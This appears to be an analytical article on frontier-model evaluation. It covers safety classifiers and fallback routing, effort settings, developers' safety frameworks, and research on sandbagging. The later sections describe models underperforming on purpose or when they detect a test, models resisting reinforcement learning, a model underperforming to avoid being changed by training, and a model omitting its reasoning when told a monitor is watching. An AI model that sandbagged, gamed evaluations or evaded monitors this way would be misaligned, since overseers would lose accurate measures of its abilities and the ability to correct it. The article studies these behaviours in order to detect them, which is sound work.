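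Anthropic reported in its launch announcement that the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, and that Fable performed effectively the same as Mythos in the rest. On SWE-bench Pro, the two scored 80.0% and 80.3%. The gap was larger on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where Mythos scored 88.0% at high effort, Fable 84.3% and Opus 4.8 82.7%. In 20.9% of Fable's attempts, a classifier fired and Opus did the rest of the task.

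Fable therefore lost 3.7 points of Mythos's 5.3-point lead over Opus, although Opus took over in only about a fifth of attempts. If the flagged attempts had been typical of the test, the loss would have been about 0.209 × 5.3 = 1.1 points. Mythos's lead may be largest on tasks that trigger the classifiers, or Opus may do worse when it takes over a partly finished task. With five attempts per task, some of the difference could also be due to chance.

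Fable made no progress on Anthropic's cyber tasks when the company ran it in a mode that blocked requests flagged by its classifiers instead of passing them to Opus. Mythos 5, which has the same weights, was the strongest model Anthropic had tested on such tasks. Fable's result is a fair measure of the classifiers, at least against people who don't try to evade them, but not of what the model can do.

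### What happened to outside testers' scores

Outside testers could use Mythos 5 only if Anthropic invited them, so most tested Fable. How often they ran into the safeguards depended heavily on the subject. The first and fourth rows of this table come from Anthropic, and the others from *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch.

| Where Fable 5 was in use | Share that triggered a safeguard |
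|---|---|
| Ordinary use | Under 5% of sessions |
| Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index | About 8% of tasks |
| Humanity's Last Exam, run by Artificial Analysis | 9% of questions |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 20.9% of attempts |
| Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks | About 35% of tasks |
| Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |

Artificial Analysis counted Opus's answers as Fable's and published the blended score, which put Fable first on its index. Vals AI published two sets of scores, one that included Opus's answers and one that treated every refusal as a failure. Treating refusals as failures lowered Fable's overall score only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, its score fell from 93.18% to 55.56% and its rank from second to 94th.

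The second, lower GPQA score reflects almost nothing about Fable's knowledge of science, since Anthropic measured 94.1% for Mythos 5 on the same questions. A reader who saw only that lower score would think a very capable model was mediocre. The gap between Fable's two scores is the share of questions that Opus answered correctly after Fable refused them, so the classifiers must have blocked at least 37% of the test.

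Agents' Last Exam separated the tasks that Fable completed by itself from those that Opus took over. Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed by itself, compared with 15.8% for Opus 4.8 and 23.8% for GPT-5.5. The pass rate on the tasks Opus took over was 17.6%, and the composite was 22.0%. With 35% of tasks diverted, the composite should be about 21%, so the published rates may count tasks in different ways. Leaving out the diverted tasks gives a cleaner measure of Fable, but only on subjects that its classifiers don't flag, which are the wrong subjects for a dangerous-capability evaluation.

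The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests abstract reasoning, didn't run its verified test on these models. Anthropic keeps the prompts sent to them and their answers for 30 days, and the foundation didn't want to hand over its private questions on those terms.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* argues that the safeguards make it impossible to measure Fable's capabilities directly. A score without the classifiers describes a version the public can't use, and a score with them may be out of date as soon as Anthropic adjusts them. This is right about the public product but too strong as a claim about the model, because Anthropic and the testers it invites can measure Mythos 5. Anthropic used Mythos or a helpful-only version for its biology evaluations. Outsiders can't repeat those evaluations, so they have to rely on the reported results.

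Anthropic could make that easier by publishing separate Fable and Mythos scores for more tests. The system card's main summary gives both scores for only four. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi asked for both on every benchmark, along with the share of attempts that triggered a safeguard.

### Later versions of Fable

The Batch was right to worry about adjustments. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), an August update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across the company's products, mainly on everyday questions about health and biology. If one tester ran a set of biology questions on Fable 5 in June and another ran the same set in September, they could therefore have got different scores even though the model's weights were identical.

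Fable 5.1 also allowed some searching for vulnerabilities, but Anthropic designed its safeguards to block the same risky exchanges as before. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the current versions as one underlying model, still split into two products, with the strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable only.

According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, flagged requests about biology, chemistry or AI development currently go to Opus 5, and those about offensive hacking go to the older Opus 4.8. Attempts to extract the model's reasoning get no answer from any model. The classifiers check everything Fable reads, including files and search results, so a document supplied with a test can trigger a fallback even when the question is harmless. In the apps, the conversation then stays on Opus until the user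 switches back.

### Telling risk from difficulty in a log

A score can fall by the same amount whether a classifier blocks a question as too risky or a system spends too little effort on it because it looks easy. More effort won't help if the request was blocked, while too little thinking may remain a problem even with access to Mythos. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists the records a tester can use to tell the two causes apart on the API.

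| What happened | Refusal or fallback record | Model named in the response | Thinking tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A classifier blocked the request | Stop reason "refusal", often with a category such as "cyber" or "bio" | The requested model | Not a sign of how hard the task looked |
| Another model then answered | A fallback block that names both models | The fallback model | Belong to the fallback model |
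| The conversation had fallen back earlier | No fallback block, but a fallback entry in the usage record | The fallback model | Belong to the fallback model |
| The requested model thought too little | None | The requested model | Few or none |

The case in the third row is the easiest to miss. For about an hour after a fallback, the API can send later requests in the same conversation straight to the weaker model without any classifier firing, so a tester who counts only refusals will attribute Opus's later work to Fable. After a fallback, the main token count covers only the model that produced the final answer, so a tester who wants to know how long Fable thought has to check the separate record of each attempt.

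Evaluation software can collect some of this automatically. Inspect, a testing tool from the UK AISI, records classifier refusals with their category and lets an evaluator specify a fallback model. Claude Code records a switch between models in a separate log event, not in the answer, so some testers had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work.

Thinking-token counts are more useful once the tester has set aside every attempt that involved a classifier. The counts should come from the usage record, because the dispute over Laurenzo's analysis showed that a model may have reasoned even when the reasoning text is missing. If many failures used few thinking tokens, the tester would have reason to retest at higher effort or with plainer wording, and to repeat the original test unchanged to allow for luck.

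This method works only if the company records what it does. At launch, Fable 5 also had safeguards that made it less effective at developing leading AI models. When they applied, the system did not switch to another model or tell the user. thezvi quotes Anthropic's estimate that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Two days after the release, Willison (2026) posted a statement in which Anthropic apologised and promised a visible fallback to Opus 4.8 instead. Until that change, someone testing Fable 5's skill at AI research could have received answers from a weakened model that were still labelled as Fable 5's, with no refusal in the log.

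## What developers and safety frameworks say about the effort used in testing

Developers can switch off the classifiers, pick a version of the model and set its effort, while outside testers have to work around default settings and fallbacks. Developers describe some of these choices in their system cards.

### The case that developers have closed the gap

OpenAI's evaluators test a named model directly, without a router, at an effort level they choose. For the August 2026 versions of GPT-5.6, they ran the capability tests at maximum effort. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published a month earlier, replaces single scores with curves across effort levels, so readers can check whether a model was still improving at the top setting. The evaluators also used high-compute setups before concluding that GPT-5.6 was below Critical in cybersecurity, the level above High. Two versions, Sol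 and Terra, could find vulnerabilities and build parts of attacks, but couldn't carry out a whole attack on a well-defended target by themselves.

GPT-6 Astra did reach Critical two months later. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), security experts set it to attack a browser and an operating system at "Ultra" effort, with up to 64 subagents, which are helper agents that each take on part of the job. Astra didn't rush the task, working for 29 hours before it broke into the browser. The experts then noticed that the build it had attacked lacked some security features, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official release.

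On some tests, more effort no longer raises the score. In ExploitBench, a model has to turn 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, into working attacks. Astra got the full score even at the lowest effort OpenAI tried. This result may be inflated because Astra had memorised some flaws. In one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different one and used that instead.

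Newer models' performance may also drop less when they answer without written reasoning. The UK AISI estimated that Astra, without writing any reasoning, has an even chance of solving a competition mathematics problem that takes a person 31 minutes. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 3.6 minutes. AISI warned that Astra's estimate may be too high if the problems had leaked into its training data.

Evaluators who work this way are therefore unlikely to miss much hacking capability through haste. The argument is weaker for biology, where several of the tests consist of short questions.

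### An upper bound and a lower bound

OpenAI ran the tests behind its August capability results at maximum effort to get an upper bound, but it also calls the results "a lower bound for potential capabilities", because better prompts, fine-tuning, longer runs or different scaffolds could bring out more. These descriptions can both be right, because maximum effort usually gives the best score among the effort settings, but an attacker can change other things as well. In the worked model's notation, a test at maximum effort comes close to F at best, and A may be much higher.

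In Astra's browser test, for example, experts could supervise the model for safety, but OpenAI didn't let them pass on knowledge or ideas because it wanted to measure what Astra could do alone. A criminal with the same expertise would steer the model away from dead ends. The argument Redwood Research sets out for inferring a ceiling on risk from a test score needs an upper bound that allows for such help.

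### Versions that work in parallel

In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI used the ordinary reasoning model to represent the parallel "pro" version on most tests. It tested the pro version separately on biology, where the model was close to a threshold. This is a sensible way to limit testing, as long as the ordinary model's scores are a good guide to which thresholds are close.

Critics publicly objected that OpenAI had released GPT-5.4 Pro without a system card. Someone replied that GPT-5.4 Thinking had one, but the critics were right that it didn't cover the Pro version. Whether the omission hid anything depends on how much Pro's extra compute helped, which remained unresolved.

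OpenAI did publish some separate results for GPT-5.5 Pro. In a test of designing DNA sequences that bind strongly to certain proteins, Pro's designs beat those of a free design program 16.5% of the time, compared with 13.8% for ordinary GPT-5.5. The threshold was 90%. In a test of identifying which proteins would bind to a target, Pro scored 0.0% and the ordinary model 0.4%, against a threshold of 30%. Both models were below the threshold in each test, so parallel compute made no difference to either decision.

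We can't infer much about short written questions from these two results. A Pro version has to choose one answer, so it would gain less than the roughly 19 points that ten fresh attempts added in AISI's runs on Humanity's Last Exam. But even half that gain would matter on a biology test with a margin of ten points.

### How much work the top setting buys

Models do different amounts of work at their maximum effort setting. GPT-6 Sol, released in September 2026, uses fewer tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitGym, where models try to turn 869 known vulnerabilities into working attacks, GPT-6 Sol did better at the same number of output tokens, but its success rate peaked at 22.1%. GPT-5.6 Sol used many more tokens and reached 30.3%. On SEC-Bench Pro, where models search for flaws in JavaScript engines, the two scored about the same at similar token counts, but GPT-6 Sol's best score was 66.3%,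 compared with 79.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

GPT-6 Sol might have outperformed its predecessor if it had worked for as long, or it may have run out of useful approaches, in which case more tokens would not have helped. Evaluators could find out by making it continue or by restarting it on the tasks it failed.

OpenAI placed GPT-6 Sol below Critical in cybersecurity after finding that it performed about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol. A gain of ten points on ExploitGym would have weakened that finding, but it probably wouldn't have reversed the decision, because GPT-6 Sol was far behind Astra on other tests. On vulnerabilities disclosed after its training data ended, which it couldn't have memorised, Astra succeeded 31.5% of the time, compared with 5.5% for GPT-6 Sol.

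Astra sometimes wrote no reasoning even at the highest effort levels. When OpenAI told it to attack a decoy server and mentioned that a monitor was reading its reasoning, some of its attacks succeeded with tool calls alone. The mention of a monitor seems a likelier cause of the missing reasoning than the apparent difficulty of the task. Still, these attempts are further evidence that a report has to give the tokens used as well as the effort setting.

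OpenAI's always-on agents, called dots, have a time budget in addition to an effort setting. When OpenAI tested Astra with a simulated clock and a one-year budget, Astra spent less simulated time on its tasks. OpenAI suggests that such an unusual setting may have reduced its engagement. A larger time budget can thus lead to less work, though these tests measured whether Astra respected warnings, not what it was capable of.

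Some tests also limit time or compute in ways that no effort setting could make up for. In PostTrainBench, an agent has to improve a small open model by training it further, and OpenAI cut the time limit from ten hours to five. In its version of MLE-Bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, OpenAI first uses a system with extra test-time compute to produce strong solutions. It then compares the tested model's solutions, which are produced without that system, against those strong solutions to rank them. This is a reasonable way to compare models, but someone who built a similar system could get better results than the score suggests. Both tests belong to the AI self-improvement category, in which OpenAI placed Astra below High.

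### How far the scores are from the thresholds

A small allocation gap matters only if a score is close to a threshold. This table lists biology tests on which OpenAI's recent models scored below the indicative thresholds. The first row is for the High level and the others are for Critical. In biology, Critical means that a model can help an expert create a new kind of threat or can carry out the whole process of creating a threat without human involvement.

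| What the model has to do | Threshold | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix errors in published lab procedures (ProtocolQA) | 54% | 44.1% | 41.4% |
| Pick out the protein that binds to a target | 30% | 5.3% | 0.0% |
| Design DNA sequences that bind strongly | 90% | 12.6% | 11.3% |
| Predict how well altered virus shells assemble | 0.600 | 0.529 | 0.528 |
| Predict how mutations change a human protein | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

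The first three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol come from the August version. The shell test uses a rank correlation, and the mutation test uses R², the share of variation that the predictions explain.

ProtocolQA has 108 questions, so GPT-5.6 Sol needed about 11 more right answers to reach the threshold. Suppose it answered a share h of the questions too hastily, and that enough reasoning would have raised its success on those questions by Δ points. The allocation gap is then

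gap = h × Δ.

If more reasoning raises success by 30 points, as in the worked example, the model would have had to hurry through a third of the questions to lose ten points. If it raises success by 12 points, as thinking did on graduate-level science questions in Xu and colleagues' experiment, the model would have had to hurry through four fifths of them. That seems unlikely at maximum effort, although Claude Opus 5 answered 78% of one set of forced-choice prompts at that setting without visible reasoning. Token counts for the failed questions would show whether anything similar happened here.

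The same calculation nearly rules out rushing as the reason for the low DNA score. For that to be the explanation, reasoning would have had to add 77 points even if the model had rushed every question.

The protein test has a different problem, which is that a model might pass it by guessing. Each task shows the model five candidates, exactly one of which binds, but OpenAI doesn't tell the model that there is only one. A task counts as passed if any of four attempts succeeds. If success means naming exactly the right protein, a model that knew there was one binder could guess at random and pass 59% of the tasks (1 − 0.8⁴), almost twice the threshold. Some intermediate versions of Astra inferred from a variable name in the test software that there was only one binder, which was one reason OpenAI retired the test. That information wouldn't help in a real project, where nobody knows in advance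 how many candidates will work.

GPT-6 Sol had the narrowest miss. On 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge, it scored 79.2% against a threshold of 80%, a difference of about half a question. OpenAI takes the most common of 32 answers to each question. This removes much of the effect of occasional haste, because a few rushed answers won't outnumber the rest. It doesn't help if the model rushes all 32 because the question looks easy.

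### Refusals as a model for handling haste

Refusals lowered some of Astra's scores much more than reduced effort plausibly could. On the same 60 questions, it scored 63.3%, or 90.0% when OpenAI counted every refusal as a right answer. On TroubleshootingBench, a set of questions about unpublished lab procedures, the same change raised its score from 48.4% to 63.5%. Its ProtocolQA score rose only to 45.4%, still well below the threshold for that test.

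OpenAI reasons that a refusal doesn't show what the model knows, so the safe assumption is that it knows the answer. Evaluators could treat haste the same way, by counting every wrong answer given with very little reasoning as correct and reporting the result next to the ordinary score. If a model scored 44% and gave wrong answers with very little reasoning to another 5% of the questions, the cautious score would be 49%. Haste of that kind could not then explain why the model fell short of a 54% threshold. This method would overstate the model's ability on tests where it answers briefly because it doesn't know the answer, and it would miss wrong answers that took some reasoning but needed more. However, it would take almost no extra work, because developers already have the token counts.

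For the Critical biology tests, OpenAI also tried a helpful-only version of Astra. It did worse than the ordinary version on the protein mutations test (0.35 compared with 0.40) and slightly better on two others. OpenAI reported whichever result was closer to the threshold. This is a sound practice when both measurements are imperfect, and evaluators could extend it to different effort levels and wordings.

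Although Astra is a very capable model, it did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on several biology tests. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that scores on the High-level biology tests fell slightly again with Astra's successor, and worries that the model may recognise tests and underperform on purpose. More refusals, fewer tokens and chance could also lower the scores. On ProtocolQA, Astra and the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol differ by only three questions.

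### Decisions that rest on low scores

In August, a higher ProtocolQA score would not have changed the status of either GPT-5.6 model, because OpenAI already treated both as High. Both had also passed the other three High-level biology tests. In September, OpenAI treated GPT-6 Sol and Luna as High too, although each passed only two of the four tests.

Low scores matter more when they justify skipping a test. In August, OpenAI didn't rerun the virus-shell test because two of the three Critical tests had already scored below their thresholds, and the outcome depended on the majority. The skipped test had the narrowest margin, but its result couldn't have changed the outcome under that rule. Low effort by the model could have changed the outcome only if it had lowered at least one of the other two scores by a very large amount.

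OpenAI also skipped the August tests of AI self-improvement because GPT-5.6 Sol performed much like the July version on several general tests. For GPT-6 Luna, it skipped the Critical biology tests because Luna had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on every High-level test. In both cases, OpenAI used scores on one set of tests to decide not to run another. If a model spent less effort on the first set, that decision would rest on scores that understate its ability.

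The pace of releases makes such shortcuts attractive. After the September models, OpenAI published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) on 7 October, *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), about GPT-6.1 Terra, on 26 October, and *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. Mowshowitz reports that by then GPT-6.2 Sol had reached Critical in cybersecurity and GPT-6.2 Astra had reached High in AI self-improvement. These ratings show how soon after one model is found to be below a threshold a closely related model can be found to have reached it, but they don't prove that the September tests underestimated anything, because the models are newer.

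How OpenAI counts attempts can also determine whether a model passes. In its simulated networks, a model passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 trials, which is close to how an attacker would count. On CVE-Bench, a test of breaking into web applications, OpenAI averages the results of single attempts to check whether a model is consistent enough to avoid detection. GPT-5.6 Luna fell below the High threshold on that test, but a patient attacker willing to set off alarms might have achieved more with it.

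### Anthropic's and Google's choices

Anthropic chooses which version of a model to test based on the question. In the June 2026 card, it used Mythos 5 and a helpful-only version. This addresses fallbacks and many refusals, but it does not settle how much effort the model used. The card's general scores come from several effort settings.

Anthropic has also strengthened safeguards without waiting for a clear test result. In May 2025, it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections, called ASL-3, because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them. A doubtful low score matters less when a developer has to rule out a danger before relaxing its safeguards.

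Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, evaluators set an alert threshold below each critical capability level to leave time to respond before a model reaches that level. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks, although Google concluded that it was below the critical level. This margin protects against underestimates caused by low effort only if it's wider than the elicitation gap, which nobody has measured for wording and effort together. Google also published a separate model card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that reasons in parallel. Critics wanted OpenAI to do the same for GPT-5.4 Pro.

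### Content safety at low effort

OpenAI ran its August content-safety tests at the lowest effort setting, Instant, so the results don't show how often the model refuses at higher settings such as Extra High. Paying users can raise the effort with ChatGPT's slider, and someone who wants harmful help has good reason to, because the model's help would be more useful there.

More reasoning could make a model refuse more often or less often. A model that thinks for longer may notice that a harmless-looking request is part of something dangerous, or it may find reasons to interpret the request charitably. The July and August results for GPT-5.6 are consistent with both effects. Luna avoided disallowed gore in 58.5% of July's test conversations and 86.5% of August's, while its score for extremism fell from 98.1% to 92.5%. However, the August versions are different models, and OpenAI warns against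 comparing scores across cards, so these changes may have nothing to do with effort.

The Astra card has better evidence, because OpenAI ran several behaviour tests on one model under different settings. Astra continued despite a warning in 17.4% of attempts at maximum reasoning, and in 15.0% to 17.2% with a time budget instead. When its search tool was broken, it failed to tell the user in 1.6% of attempts at maximum reasoning and in 2.5% to 3.3% with a time budget. These small differences are mildly reassuring, but none of the tests involved a user asking for dangerous information, and the differences could be larger in another model.

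### What invited testers could see

Some outside organisations get much more access than the public. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested early versions of Astra, including a helpful-only one, with the production classifiers off. Astra scored 57.8% on SecureBio's virology test, which excluded refused questions from the score instead of counting them as successes. Applying the same rule to OpenAI's run on SecureBio's virology questions gives about 60%, so the two results roughly agree.

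The security company Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither solved any of the seven hardest. Invited testers provide a useful check on a developer's results, but the card doesn't give the effort level for either organisation's tests, which makes a low score from an outside team hard to interpret.

AISI had limited time and couldn't complete its tests of whether monitors can follow Astra's reasoning in long tasks with tools. The interface also left out many reasoning summaries, up to 80% in long simulated cyberattacks. When summaries are missing, a tester can't read the reasoning to find out whether the model considered a step and rejected it or never thought about it. Token counts would still show how much the model reasoned, but not what it reasoned about.

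### What the frameworks require

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework says evaluators should try to match everything the attacker in their threat model could extract, using the highest capability tier of system settings, a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, and the best scaffolds available. Read literally, the highest tier includes Pro versions, so results for an ordinary version meet this standard only if the extra compute wouldn't matter. The framework also treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound, which explains the wording in the cards.

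In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to testing versions of its models without the safety training that could hide their abilities, and to accounting for what an attacker could gain from scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompting. The policy required a new assessment after six months' worth of improvements in elicitation, even if the model hadn't changed. That rule suits the problem of uneven effort, because a better prompt for getting a model to think makes old scores out of date.

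The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories commit to state-of-the-art elicitation that minimises the risk of underestimating a model, and the Code lists test-time compute among the things they can adjust. They must also at least match the elicitation abilities of people who might misuse the model. Such a person could respond to a poor answer by rephrasing the question to make it look harder, so this duty arguably covers wording too, though the Code doesn't mention apparent difficulty.

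The commitments in all three texts concern what evaluators make available to a model, and none sets a minimum for how much reasoning the model does.

Independent reviewers have given company frameworks low marks. In 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored twelve of them on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best existing practice from all twelve would have scored 52%. The criteria range from setting risk limits to corporate governance, so a company with a low score may still test its models at full effort.

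## Experiments on models that underperform deliberately

A framework could require a minimum amount of reasoning and still miss a model that underperforms on purpose. A model that chooses how long to think could sandbag by thinking less, which would look the same as thinking less without intending to underperform.

In the main experiments on sandbagging, researchers made models hide an ability by means other than reducing effort, such as copying a weaker model's answers, so the results are only indirect evidence about effort. But they show which methods recover an ability that a model isn't displaying, and how easily evaluators mistake an innocent failure for a deliberate one.

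### Abilities behind a password

In competitive sport, sandbagging means playing below one's ability to gain an advantage later. Van der Weij and colleagues applied the term to AI evaluations in *AI Sandbagging* (2024) and showed that models could lower their performance to resemble less capable systems.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) introduced a way to measure how well evaluators can recover a hidden ability. They trained a model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. On programming problems, a model with 7 billion parameters answered like one with 1 billion until it was given the password. Evaluators can use the password to measure the hidden ability, then check how much of it a method recovers without the password.

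Their definition of a hidden ability also covers abilities that a model fails to show because it spends little effort, even if nobody meant to hide them. A model has an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out without supplying the ability itself. The ability is hidden from an evaluator who doesn't know that prompt. If a model finds the fault in the date function only when asked to think carefully, that request works like a password.

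Fine-tuning on correct demonstrations recovered most of the hidden performance. One demonstration was often enough for tasks that required a long answer, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Demonstrations from a weak model raised performance above that model's own level but did not fully restore it. Reinforcement learning also recovered most of the hidden performance in many cases, provided it started from good enough demonstrations.

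Hofstätter and colleagues compared more methods in *The Elicitation Game* (2025), including worked examples in the prompt and training a model not to refuse. Fine-tuning was generally the most effective.

### An auditing game

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether evaluators could tell which models were deliberately underperforming, or "sandbagging". The UK AISI ran the game with two partners. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to identify the sandbaggers. The last two columns show how likely the blue team considered each model to be sandbagging.

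| Model | What it was | Without training the models | After training was allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | A sandbagger on most of its tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | A sandbagger on hacking tasks only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Innocent; overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Innocent; sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Innocent; a small model made to look large | 95% | 95% |

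The blue team first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal activity, then another 80 in which it could also train them. To win, it had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% to sandbaggers and at most 50% to models that weren't sandbagging, so it probably exaggerated its confidence. It got one model right in the first phase and two in the second. Both sandbaggers came from the same Llama model and there was only one blue team, so these counts aren't enough to estimate how often evaluators would succeed.

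The false alarms suggest that an evaluator with high expectations could mistake a short, careless answer for deliberate underperformance. Yew was a small model that looked larger because it had extra layers that did nothing. The blue team expected a model of that size to be more capable, and found it suspicious when Yew repeated commands that had already failed. An AI agent that analysed transcripts for the team noted that Baobab had scored 49.9%, and suggested that the model was aiming for a score that would look neither weak nor strong.

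Prompting was little help. Cedar gained less from it than some innocent models did, and even unrelated prompts sometimes raised innocent models' scores. A score that rises when an evaluator rewords the question is therefore poor evidence of sandbagging. Formatting could also affect performance. The red team had trained Oak to underperform when its tool description used the usual four-space indentation and to work normally when it used two spaces.

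Training worked much better. The blue team took a question that a model struggled with, trained the model repeatedly on one correct answer from a stronger model, and kept the version that scored highest on the test. This recovered all of Cedar's hidden ability. The team ran out of time to try it on Oak's hacking tasks, but a later run raised Oak's score on them by about 35 points. Oak had been hiding only 13 points, so the size of a gain doesn't reliably show how much a model was holding back. Models that weren't holding back also improved. Baobab, for example, gained 10 points on graduate-level science questions. Some of these gains may be luck, because the team used the test itself to pick the best version.

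Training the models not to refuse recovered none of their hidden performance, and most scores fell. A helpful-only model could therefore still be sandbagging. *The Elicitation Game* had found such training useful, perhaps because its training data were closer to the test.

### Models that resist reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning on demonstrations requires correct answers for the model to copy, which may not exist for tasks beyond human experts. Reinforcement learning requires only a way to score the model's own attempts, but it can strengthen only what the model tries. The method that Xu and colleagues adapted compares eight responses to the same problem, so the model learns nothing from a problem if all eight fail.

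Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, studied models that deliberately avoid good answers so that training can't reinforce those answers. They trained Qwen3-14B, an open model, to underperform, then used reinforcement learning to try to restore its ability. On a test of writing code for graphics chips, a version that was only instructed to underperform recovered within 100 training steps. A version that had been trained to underperform stayed well below its real ability for over 500 steps.

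On multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, a model trained to give wrong answers improved from 25% accuracy to over 50% after further training. Another, trained to choose the shortest answer, didn't improve. Jang and colleagues argue that the second model's attempts were too uniform for training to compare. That explanation is probably incomplete. The model followed its rule about 80% of the time, so if its lapses were random, at least one of eight attempts would break the rule on 83% of questions. The lapses may instead have clustered on certain questions. Training would also reinforce the rule whenever the shortest answer was right.

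A model that consistently rushes, even unintentionally, could make reinforcement learning fail in the same way. If a model thinks carefully about a question on 10% of attempts, there is a 57% chance that at least one of eight attempts will be careful, and training can reward that attempt. If it thinks carefully on only 1% of attempts, the chance falls to 8%.

The more realistic models in the study underperformed only when their input contained signs of a test. One model normally passed about 65% of the checks on its code, but only about 20% when the code imported Inspect, the UK AISI's testing tool. Reinforcement learning at least doubled the score of a version trained briefly to underperform this way, but failed to do so for a version trained longer. Another model, which answered biology questions with a search tool, ran poor searches whenever a tag marked a question as part of an evaluation.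 Under reinforcement learning, it improved on untagged questions and got worse on tagged ones, although the training rewarded correct answers to both.

Training on demonstrations quickly undid the underperformance. Ten steps of fine-tuning raised the biology model from 80% to 98% on tagged questions, and both coding models recovered within about 100 steps of training on examples from a smaller model. That is encouraging for evaluators who lack expert demonstrations, but Jang and colleagues kept only the examples that scored well, which again requires a way to recognise a right answer.

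The researchers tested only one family of models and one type of reinforcement learning, so a stronger method might have overcome the models' resistance. *Resisting RL Elicitation of Biosecurity Capabilities*, a 2025 workshop paper by several of the same researchers, had already reported that such resistance can fail under some conditions.

### Noise, monitors and internal signals

Adding random noise to a model's weights can disrupt deliberate underperformance before it destroys the model's ability. In Jang and colleagues' coding test, moderate noise raised scores when the sign of an evaluation was present and lowered them when it wasn't. Taylor and colleagues found a weaker effect. The best noise level multiplied scores by an average of 1.09 on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 1.04 on tasks where they weren't. For models that underperformed only because they were instructed to,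 the figure was about 2. Picking the best of several noise levels would produce a small gain by chance alone.

An AI monitor given only the final code and a short justification reliably distinguished Jang and colleagues' models from smaller models that really lacked the ability, though Jang and colleagues' models reasoned explicitly about underperforming. In the other study, the blue team read transcripts but didn't catch Cedar. A simple classifier applied to Cedar's internal activity did detect signs of deception, but similar classifiers also raised false alarms about Baobab, and the blue team didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

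Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, examined how a prompt that encouraged wrong answers affected the internal workings of four open models. They measured which attention heads, the components that carry information between words, varied together from question to question. The density of these links within groups of related heads fell in every model, but the smallest drop was 0.31 percentage points, and rewording the honest prompt could change the figure by up to 0.24 points.

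Switching off the heads that had lost the most links recovered more ability than switching off random ones, and it lowered accuracy by at most 1.25 points when the model was answering honestly. The researchers found those heads by comparing honest and dishonest answers from the same model, but an evaluator may have no answers known to be honest. They also measured at the end of the prompt, before the model answered, so the method wouldn't show whether a model was cutting its reasoning short.

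### Underperformance in commercial models

Researchers had made all these models underperform. There is less evidence that commercial models do so unprompted. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its monitoring had found no instances of sandbagging by Claude Mythos 5.1. That monitoring covered use inside the company, where a model would have less to gain from looking weak than in a dangerous-capability test.

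OpenAI checked whether GPT-6 Astra could underperform when told to. On 400 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, the instruction lowered its accuracy from 84.8% to 68.9%. This drop of about 16 points exceeds the roughly ten points by which GPT-5.6 Sol missed the ProtocolQA threshold. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that tried to underperform covertly. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that its findings on monitoring come largely from tests that pushed the model to avoid detection, so they are evidence of the model's ability to do so, not its inclination.

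Jang and colleagues gave 12 leading models virology questions and a possible motive to underperform. The models could read files about their training and what their scores would lead to. They underperformed to avoid being changed by training in 56 of 240 trials (23.3%) with the fullest set of files and 43 of 240 (17.9%) with the barest, a difference that could be chance. Many models reasoned about their training but didn't act on it. The rates can't be carried over to ordinary tests, because the researchers designed the situation to tempt the models and an AI judge inferred the motives from the models' written reasoning.

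### Noticing the test at high effort

A model that recognises a test might try harder, hold back or treat the task as unimportant. According to OpenAI's system card, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra remarked in its reasoning that it was in an evaluation in 41.1% of samples at xhigh effort and 50.6% at max. The figure for the older GPT-5.5 was 27.7% at xhigh.

Longer reasoning might explain the rise from 41.1% to 50.6% by itself. Suppose Astra makes such remarks at a constant rate λ per token of reasoning. The share of samples with at least one remark is then

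1 − e^(−λL),

where L is the length of the reasoning. An increase of one third in L would be enough to produce the whole rise. Astra could have been equally aware of the test at both settings, with more room to mention it at max.

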